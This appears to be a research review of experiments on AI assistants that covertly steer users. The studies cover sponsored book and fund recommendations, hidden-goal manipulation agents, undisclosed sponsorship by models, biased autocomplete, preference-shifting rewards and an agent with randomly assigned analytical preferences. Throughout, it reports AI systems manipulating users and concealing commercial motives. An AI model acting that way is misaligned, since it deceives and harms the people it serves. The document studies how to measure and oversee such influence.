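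Concealment also reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%, as the models toned down their descriptions. The override rate therefore rose from 39% to 59%, even though a smaller share of people noticed anything. Using overrides to measure vigilance would wrongly suggest that people were more alert to the chatbot that hid its purpose better.

The "Sponsored" label nearly doubled the share of people who reported bias, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so labelling may still have a modest benefit. The researchers also ran the labelled and concealing conditions about two weeks after the others, so the people being compared were not randomised at the same time. Even so, more than half of the people who had received a warning picked a book labelled "Sponsored".

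Of the people who saw warnings and labels, 60% reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot described the books. The wording of the question could also explain the result, because someone might reasonably say that an openly labelled advertisement isn't biased.

People can fail to override a promotion for at least two reasons. Some didn't notice it, so they had no reason to resist it. Others saw the label, read the description and were persuaded to want the book. A third group would have picked the same book from a plain list. The sales record is the same for all of them. Comparing randomised conditions can give a rough estimate of how many people fall into each group, but a shop can't work this out from its sales figures alone.

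*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which the advertisements were harder to pick out. Tang and Shin asked 179 people to do everyday online tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that inserted undisclosed advertisements, or one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. The participants didn't know the study was about advertising. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get one that recommended a particular calorie-tracking app.

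Half of the people who got labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many of the tasks, yet many people preferred the replies that contained them and called those replies friendlier and more helpful. In the book experiment, persuasion didn't lower people's ratings either. They scored their experience at 4.2 out of 5 with both the plain and the persuading chatbot, and at 3.8 with search.

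An override is hard to define in Tang and Shin's experiment. The person wanted a diet plan, not an app. If they follow the plan but never install the app, they may have recognized the advertisement and rejected it, or they may dislike counting calories. There is no override button, and no obvious list of recommendations from which to calculate an override rate.

### Swapping the book for a dollar

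Salvi and colleagues gave people a late chance to override. They first offered each person $1 in place of the book, then explained the study's purpose, identified the sponsored books and repeated the offer.

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Of these, took the dollar after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 133 of 402 | 10 (8%) |
| Plain chatbot | 122 of 403 | 14 (11%) |
| Persuading chatbot | 152 of 404 | 26 (17%) |
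| Labelled chatbot | 155 of 400 | 23 (15%) |
| Concealing chatbot | 154 of 403 | 24 (16%) |

Seventeen people across the five conditions asked for the book after all. On net, the share of people keeping a book fell by about 5 percentage points with each of the three chatbots instructed to persuade, 3 points with the plain chatbot, and about 1 point with search. The fall with search could easily be due to chance.

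Salvi and colleagues take the initial decisions as evidence of real conviction. If the persuading chatbot had merely worn people down, they argue, people would have dumped the book as soon as someone offered cash, and they kept it at least as often as people in the other conditions. That is a fair point, but the offer is a blunt instrument. In every condition more than 60% took the dollar before they knew anything about sponsorship, so most people had no book left to reject by the time they had a reason to. Those who still had one could reject it but not replace it. A reader who felt tricked but wanted a novel for the weekend had to choose between the one they had and a dollar, which is far less than the price of another. The counts also include everyone who kept a book, whether or not it was sponsored. (And standing by a choice is a different thing from a lasting change in taste, which this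 experiment did not measure.)

People with the labelled chatbot already knew which books were sponsored, yet the disclosure in the debriefing lowered their keep rate as much as it did other participants'. The debriefing presented the study as one about manipulation, and Salvi and colleagues infer that these people learned something from it that they had not learned from the labels.

None of this shows how many people ended up with the wrong book. The sponsored title was sometimes the best of the five for that reader, and taste in novels has no objective standard to judge each choice against, so we can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

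### A fund that is always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave 2,300 investors recruited online a choice that did have a right answer. Each investor received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six rounds. They decided once how much to put into an index fund every round, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One took 2 units from each round's investment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

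payout = (amount invested per round − fee per round) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Both funds grow at the same rate, so growth doesn't affect which one returns more. For someone investing 100 a round, the fund with the 9% fee returns 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 times the growth, and the other returns 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 times. For someone investing 45, the figures are 39.1 and 37.8, so the fund with the 9% fee returns more. The two funds return the same amount when the investment is 66.7 units. At any other amount, one fund returns less than the other whatever the market does, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing it.

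The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. When the researchers asked it neutrally which of two funds was better, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, they instructed it to promote one of the two, picked at random. So when it promoted the worse fund, the cause was its instructions rather than an inability to compare the funds, which makes this a goal conflict in the strict sense.

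Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. That share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

In another condition, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as a service from the investor's bank. They told investors that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, practically the same share as without the disclosure, even though the researchers had expected it to make people sceptical. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the study could have missed a small effect but not a large one.

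Human advisers had the same task and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote, and investors knew this. Ordinary participants in the adviser role were less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 when promoting the worse. Greubel and colleagues also recruited people who said they worked as financial advisers, and paired them with 200 investors. These professionals were nearly as persuasive as the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of their clients chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbot conditions combined, a difference that could be due to chance.

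The measures from signal detection theory apply because the right answer is known. In the results below, an override means that the investor chose the fund the adviser was not promoting.

| Adviser | Hit rate (overrode the worse fund) | False-alarm rate (overrode the better fund) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 34% | 13% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 35% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
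| Ordinary participant | 49% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Professional adviser | 38% | 18% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

(The row for no adviser scores people's unaided choices against an imaginary recommendation that they never saw. The calculation treats each group of investors as if it were a single reviewer, so it is approximate.)

Sensitivity, d′, is about the same throughout, and the differences are small enough to be chance. Advice changed the criterion, c, making people much more reluctant to go against whichever fund the adviser was promoting. It didn't make them better at telling whether the adviser was right. If half of all recommendations were bad, investors would override the chatbot 24% of the time and the human advisers, who were ordinary participants, 34% of the time. Investors with human advisers would look more independent, but only because their advisers were less convincing.

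### Why the chatbot convinced people

Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each transcript was on a nine-point scale. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7, and adjusting for this difference shrank the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 points to 2.2. GPT-5 mini was also the adviser, so it might favour its own style, but a rerun with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. The advantage did not come from longer conversations, since most investors sent only one message to either kind of adviser. Both kinds argued mainly about fees. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI, and some may have trusted it more for that reason.

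Being good at the task gave only limited protection. Among people who invested 67 or more a round, 87.7% chose the better fund unaided, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the other one. Their unaided score probably overstates their understanding. Among people who invested less, only 28.1% were right unaided, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that many investors simply look for the lower percentage fee. That rule gives large investors the right answer, but it doesn't help them much when a fluent chatbot points to the other fee.

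Investors knew that the chatbot had affected them, and rated its influence on their choice at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary participants who gave advice. But they had no easy way to tell whether the chatbot's influence was good or bad for them.

### Why disclosure did so little

The bank disclosed to investors that someone had a stake in their decision, but not which fund would pay the bonus. A suspicious investor couldn't correct for the bias without knowing its direction, and so had to compare the fees alone. The chatbot was little help in checking its own advice, because its instructions limited it to three short sentences, barred it from working through all the possible payouts, and had it say it didn't know if anyone asked for details of the bank's bonus.

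Ignoring the chatbot's advice in this experiment would have made almost no difference, on average, to how often investors chose correctly. The bank's interest matched the investor's about half the time, so the harm from bad recommendations roughly cancelled the benefit from good ones. With an even split, investors with the bank's chatbot would choose correctly 63% of the time, and investors without advice did so 64% of the time. A real bank usually earns more from the fund with higher charges, so its interest would not be random, and distrusting all its advice would help investors more than it would have here.

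The "Sponsored" label identified the book the chatbot was promoting, but much of the steering was in the descriptions of the other four. A reader who saw the label and discounted the praise still had only lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives. Labelling did not change how the models wrote, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The bank's disclosure gave investors only part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because they could infer a risk from it but not any action that would reduce that risk. The label gave shoppers more of this access, but a shopper who wanted to act on it still needed a fair description of another product.

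Much regulation relies on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but Greubel and colleagues point out that this does not reveal whose interests the AI serves. Financial law goes further. In the EU, firms that give investment advice must act in the client's best interests and may not reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. In the United States, brokers cannot satisfy the best-interest rule for retail customers through disclosure alone.

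They also propose an automatic check on the recommendations themselves. If a product offers the same benefits as another available product but never pays more and sometimes pays less, the firm should not recommend it without documenting a reason specific to that client. This check would have caught every bad recommendation in their experiment, however trusting the investor was. It would not help with novels, because no novel is worse than another for every reader. For shopping, Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping the recommending system separate from commercial aims, having outsiders audit the chatbot's instructions, and restricting the persuasive techniques it may use.

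Customer satisfaction could serve as a rough warning that a chatbot is promoting a worse product. Investors rated the neutrally presented chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is real but small, so a firm would need many ratings to detect it.

### Small stakes and single sessions

The experiments gave people very little reason to be careful. At the index's average growth, picking the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 a round about 22 units, or less than 6 pence, while the bank or adviser stood to gain £2.50. In the book experiment, the researchers asked people not to look the titles up online, which removed the most obvious way to check a chatbot's claims. Both conditions probably made people easier to steer than they would be when buying a car or a pension.

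Other features of the experiments suggest that paid chatbots could influence buyers more in practice. The sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them. Larger purchases matter more, but they are often harder to judge. For example, an investor can easily overlook a fee difference of a fraction of a percentage point, which adds up over thirty years. Human sellers also give bad advice when the stakes are high. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research in which insurance agents working on commission in India recommended strictly worse policies.

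Each participant in these experiments took part in only one session. Regular users might learn to distrust a chatbot after a few disappointing books, or they might come to rely on it more. Investors learn very little from choosing a bad fund, because they never see what the other fund would have paid. These results don't justify expecting 61% of shoppers to buy whatever a commercial chatbot promotes. The gap between how many people followed the promotion and how many noticed it is probably a safer guide, since it appeared with five different models. However, the evidence comes from one kind of product.

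### Advertising in commercial chatbots

Microsoft began running ads in its chatbot in 2023. By May 2026, according to Tang and Shin, Google and OpenAI had also experimented with them, and Meta was using people's conversations with its AI tools to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT at the time and said they would not alter the chatbot's replies. If a company keeps that promise, its ads should affect people's choices more like the plain chatbot, with which 26.8% of choices were sponsored products, than like the persuading one.

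Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when their instructions favour a sponsor, without human participants. They set up 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and companies have since released newer models.

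Models that favoured the user more often did not necessarily disclose sponsorship more often. In a related test by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 89% of the time. American regulators may treat this as deceptive. In the book experiment, the shop's software added the sponsorship label automatically. If a company leaves disclosure to the model, sponsored recommendations may go unlabelled.

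## Assistants that change what the user wants

Users override a recommendation only if they still want something else when it arrives. A shopper who rejects a sponsored book wants a different one. If the chatbot's description makes them want the sponsored book, they have no reason to reject it, and the shop records an ordinary sale. An assistant that can change what users want can therefore keep a conflict out of the record without giving them what they originally wanted.

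Players in Bhat and colleagues' search game overrode the adaptive recommender less often than the others because it moved its weights towards theirs. A recommender could also lower its override rate by moving the players' weights towards its own. For example, a player with a health weight of 0.8 wants to use the armoured robot wherever the chance of a threat is above 25%, while a recommender with a weight of 0.5 never advises using it. If 12 of the 40 sites are above 25% and the player always follows their own weights, they override 12 times, or 30%. If the recommender then persuades the player that health matters less, and their weight drops to 0.6, they want the robot only where the chance of a threat is above 67%. If 4 sites are that dangerous, the override rate falls to 10%. The recommender's advice is the same as before, but the soldier now enters eight sites unprotected where the player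 would previously have sent the robot first.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that ordinary training can reward this kind of influence even if nobody intends it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time, the total is −100 after the first item, zero after the second and positive from the third onwards. Converting him is therefore the best policy over any period longer than two steps. If Bob could reject whatever he disliked, he would reject one of the first ten items.

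Bob originally wants the system never to show him this material, even if he comes to like it. Once he does, he always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, and the mathematics doesn't determine which set should count. If the same numbers described a man who hated exercise and now loves it, the influence can look welcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should optimise when preferences change. Each one either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

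### Ratings before and after a conversation

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recorded people's preferences before and after they talked to an AI agent. Each of 233 participants worked through three scenarios about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. For each one, they read an imaginary user's request and four options, one designed to suit the request and three to be harmful. For the tracker, the harmful options included one that exceeded the user's budget and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated every option out of 10, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

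All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The hidden-target agent scored 100 points if the user came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option, and nothing for the best option. Another agent had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

| Average rating, before → after | Neutral agent | Hidden target | Hidden target plus tactics |
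|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: best option | 6.22 → 7.22 | 6.41 → 5.81 | 6.49 → 5.15 |
| Purchases: target option | 5.53 → 5.74 | 5.54 → 7.04 | 5.89 → 7.55 |
| Emotional: best option | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.88 → 6.71 | 7.39 → 7.11 |
| Emotional: target option | 6.11 → 5.82 | 5.75 → 7.19 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

The groups' ratings did not differ significantly beforehand. Afterwards, people who had talked to the manipulative agents rated the target option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 standard deviations lower. In the emotional scenarios, most of the gap in ratings of the best option arose because the neutral agent raised them by a full point, while the manipulative agents hardly lowered them. Most of the harm in those scenarios was therefore the loss of good advice, which before-and-after ratings from the manipulated group alone would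 not have shown.

Sabour and colleagues treated each person's highest-rated option as their choice. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 61% of the time with the hidden-target agent, 60% with the agent that also had tactics, and 28% with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios the figures were about 42% for both manipulative agents and 13% for the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36% for purchases with the hidden-target and neutral agents. All these figures include switches from one harmful option to another.)

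The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. But besides its instruction to sell, the hidden-target agent had the participant's personality scores and was prompted to reason about their vulnerabilities.

Most participants thought well of the agents. In the purchase scenarios, 98% found the neutral agent helpful, compared with 87% for the hidden-target agent and 79% for the agent with tactics. Ratings of how sound and informative the agents were did not differ significantly. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, but 29% of people who discussed purchases with the tactics agent mentioned signs of influence, as did 13% with the hidden-target agent and nobody with the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, no more than 10% of any group mentioned such signs. These groups had about 40 people each, so the percentages are rough.

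Participants judged what would suit an imaginary user whose request stayed the same throughout. The agents changed participants' opinions about how to meet the user's goal, but not the goal itself. The researchers could therefore check judgments against the original request, since a product over the stated budget was still over budget after the conversation. They would have no such fixed standard if an assistant persuaded someone that they didn't need a budget.

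A much larger set of experiments supports the finding that a hidden goal can be enough to sway users, even without instructions to manipulate them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that was explicitly told to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version that was given a covert goal and told not to deceive, and a control group read one-sided information cards. On policy questions, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and their effects did not differ significantly. The version told to manipulate had a larger effect in some other comparisons, notably in getting people to switch supplements.

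Manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, appeared in 30% of policy replies from the version with explicit instructions and 9% of those from the version with only a covert goal. A filter for these techniques would therefore flag far fewer replies from the covert-goal version, although the two versions were about equally effective on policy.

### Rejecting every suggestion and still shifting

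An assistant can also influence people while they write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some had an autocomplete tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A second group wrote unaided, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

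On a five-point scale, people with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. The tool also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Roughly 30% of the tool's users accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too.

By the usual count, those people had an override rate of 100%. But a writer can reject a suggestion after reading it and then make the same point in their own words, and the keystroke log will record only the rejection. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, those who accepted none may have differed from the start from the group who wrote unaided. This bias probably makes the AI's influence look smaller. In an earlier experiment with 1,506 people, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) found that people whose views opposed the tool's position accepted fewer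 suggestions. If that also happened here, the people who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position than average, so their starting views are unlikely to explain why they finished closer to it.

The second Cornell experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. Attitudes again moved towards the tool's position, while the control group's didn't change. Telling people that the tool was biased, whether beforehand or immediately afterwards, made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

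Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can have motives of their own and may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a model instructed to change their minds on a political question. The warning reduced the change in attitude by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

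The contrast may come from who makes the argument. A wary person can discount an argument that the other party makes in a conversation, but with autocomplete the person writes the argument into their own essay. Williams-Ceci suggested that people might adjust their attitudes to match what they had written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the biased arguments easier to bring to mind. It isn't clear that a warning about the tool would prevent any of these, and the experiments were not designed to show which explanation is correct.

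An AI can also shift judgements unrelated to politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 67% of the time, but their own judgements still became more biased after they had worked with it. If someone's first impressions drift towards an AI's, the two will disagree less often, and the number of overrides will fall even if the person is just as likely to keep their answer when they disagree.

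### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people had to discuss or write about the subject the AI was biased on. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence on people who mostly chose their own subjects. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

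The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this briefly, at most once in a conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

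| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no vote | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on the vote could be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The effect on three questions combined, measured in standard deviations, is only just distinguishable from zero.

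Part of the explanation is that the covert group read less about basic income. The subject never came up for 40 per cent of them, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. People in the covert group averaged 3.0 conversations that touched on basic income if the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 if it argued against. The sentences that named the policy totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. By these figures, a typical person in the covert group read less about basic income in eight weeks than a typical person in the open group read in one conversation.

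Low exposure doesn't fully explain why covert persuasion had a smaller effect than open persuasion. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument raises the covert effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the open effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention persuades people much less than a sustained, information-dense conversation.

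Timing probably also increased the measured effect of the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, while in the covert group the last mention could have been weeks earlier. Among people who'd had a chance for the subject to come up within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, although these people were not a random sample. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it after seeing how small the covert effect was, so it isn't known how much of the 21-point shift lasted. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks.

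The chatbot that argued openly changed people's minds even though they rated it far more biased, and far more intent on persuading them, than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. But the experiment doesn't show that openness made it more persuasive, because it also argued for longer and stayed on the subject. People whose chatbot argued covertly were slightly more likely to think it was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the others.

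Both arms concerned basic income, so the topic can't account for the gap between 1 point and 21 points. Topic does help explain why covert argument had a much smaller effect than covert autocomplete, because every participant in the Cornell experiments wrote an essay on the disputed subject, whereas on Velez and colleagues' platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. On their five-point scales, the shift from biased autocomplete was about as large as the shift from the open conversation.

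The choice of measure also affects how large these effects look. On the yes-or-no vote, moving from neutral to mild support counts as a change, but moving from strong opposition to neutral doesn't. Sabour and colleagues' 61% counts changes in which option people rated highest, so it isn't directly comparable to Velez and colleagues' 1 point.

These results are fairly reassuring about a company that wants to shift political opinion through brief asides in everyday chats, but less so about assistants that advise on decisions. Someone who asks an investment chatbot which fund to buy has already raised the subject on which the chatbot has a goal, and will probably stay on it until they decide.

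An assistant may also change how much people want to use assistants. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI afterward, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. Going to a person instead is one way to override an assistant, and people may do it less after a month of personal conversations with an AI.

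### What to record before the assistant speaks

To interpret later overrides, researchers need to know what each person wanted, and how strongly, before the assistant could influence those preferences. In the search game, recording the player's original weight of 0.8 would show that 8 of their 36 later acceptances went against what they first wanted. If researchers recorded only the later weight of 0.6, all 36 would look like agreement.

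Asking people afterwards what they used to believe doesn't work. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models* had no prior record of opinions, so it asked people at the end what they had believed before they started. The tool had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking just beforehand may make people feel committed to the view they stated. The second Cornell experiment reduced that risk by asking weeks earlier. In everyday use, the baseline has to come from before regular use begins, because a person's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out.

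People also change their minds without manipulation. Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent raised ratings of the best option by a point. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how someone's preferences develop under a system with how they would have developed otherwise. Experimenters can make that comparison by randomly assigning some participants to use the same assistant without the suspect goal.

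The study also has to record the assistant's goal to tell which users had a conflict with it. Akbulut and colleagues separated people whose initial belief opposed the model's goal from those who already leaned towards it. They counted changes of side in the first group and beliefs that grew stronger in the second. Pooling the two groups would have mixed people who gave up a position with people who had nothing to override.

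For each recommendation, it helps to record the user's own provisional answer and everything they saw, including suggestions they rejected. Without the provisional answers, the study of faces could not have detected that people's judgements were drifting. It also helps to ask users later whether they think the advice was right, because people can move towards advice without believing in it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the participants who initially disagreed most with an AI's stock recommendations moved furthest towards them, yet rated the advice as less sound than other participants did.

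Some overrides are hard to interpret even with good records. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her second instruction would count as an override. She may have changed her mind on her own, or the assistant may have spent months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied. A comparison group could show how often people like Alice change their minds on their own, but not which of her instructions the assistant ought to follow. A study would therefore also need to ask her at the outset which changes of mind she would want the assistant to respect.

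## Data analysts and an agent with a randomly assigned preference

An analyst often starts a project with no opinion on some of the choices it will involve. For those choices there is no earlier preference to record, and sometimes no correct answer to check against either. People usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter and the AI agent does the legwork, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) puts it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026, tested that assumption. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, to analyse a dataset with a coding agent. For each of five decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know it. (Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic,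 the company that makes the agent, and Herdagdelen was on its fellowship programme.)

The participants worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to every farm or discontinue it, and would judge it by whether it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. But the board had not defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial.

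One decision was therefore how to measure it. An analyst could use crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Suppose farms with an adviser harvest 6% more from the same land but spend 4% more on seed, fuel and labour. Their yield per hectare is 6% higher, which is well above the board's threshold, but their yield per unit of cost is only about 2% higher, which is below it. Both calculations are correct. The first suits a cooperative short of land, and the second suits one short of money.

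The other three analytical decisions were similar:

- **Comparison.** About 40% of members had joined the service by choice, so they probably differed from the rest to begin with. An analyst could compare how much the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences, or compare their results directly and adjust for known differences.
- **Coverage.** The estimate could apply to the farms that had enrolled or to the whole membership.
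- **Weighting.** Every farm could count equally, or farms that produced more could count for more.

According to 新智元, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on the other side of the board's threshold. The fifth decision was the recommendation.

The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. Its hidden instructions specified which option to argue for, but also required it to be honest, leave the data alone and give up the preference if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial.

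### Why a coin flip helps

If the agent had always favoured yield per hectare and 86% of the analysts had used that measure, they might have deferred to the agent, or they might have chosen the measure anyway. Bhat and colleagues' search game had the same problem, because 28 agreements in 40 could come from trust or from coincidence.

When a coin flip sets the agent's preference, analysts who ignore the agent will still match its preference 50% of the time on average. Suppose 60% of them use yield per hectare. Their choices match the agent's preference 60% of the time when it favours that measure and 40% of the time when it favours the other one, which averages to 50%. The average would be the same however popular the measure was.

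In the trial, participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. Call the two options A and B. The effect of the agent's preference is the share of participants who choose A when the agent favours A, minus the share who choose A when it favours B. If the coin splits the cases evenly, then

share who follow the agent = ½ + ½ × effect

effect = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

or 72 percentage points. For instance, 90% of analysts might use yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 18% when the agent favours yield per unit of cost. The gap is 72 points, and the share who follow the agent is the average of 90% and 82%, which is 86%.

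The override rate was therefore 14%, or about 28 of the 200 analytical decisions. If nobody chose an option merely to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. The agent favoured that choice about half the time, so only about half of these independent decisions were counted as overrides.

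Randomly assigning the agent's preference can't establish how the agent influenced people. An analyst who weighed its argument and found it convincing counts the same as one who skimmed it and typed "ok". Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

### From the small decisions to the recommendation

The researchers publicly registered four outcomes that they intended to measure, although 17 participants had already started by then.

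| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation to roll out or discontinue | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't fit one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on an analytical decision | +53 | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the agent's preference had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so neither result about the recommendation is significant. If the p-values are two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 35 points for the recommendation, and from about −5 to 51 points for recommending against one's own estimate. Both intervals include zero as well as large effects.

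The third outcome comes closest to measuring mistakes, because an analyst who estimates a 6% gain and then recommends discontinuing the service has contradicted their own result. With 50 participants, the trial was too small to establish whether the agent led people to do that.

Participants' earlier decisions had largely determined their recommendation by the time they reached it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences on the analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The sample was small enough that some of this gap could be luck. A log of only whether analysts accepted the agent's final recommendation would not show most of this influence, because it came through choices about hectares and weights an hour earlier.

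When participants had already taken a side and the agent favoured the other, they switched 60% of the time. The effect was 53 points, so they switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them. But KIberblick reports that the agent gave its preference first in 77% of the 200 decisions, so participants can have taken a side beforehand in at most about 46. In many of the others, they probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

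Ninety per cent of the participants rated themselves proficient or expert, and all had passed a test on causal inference. But according to another Chinese article, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent swayed them. The study had fifty participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

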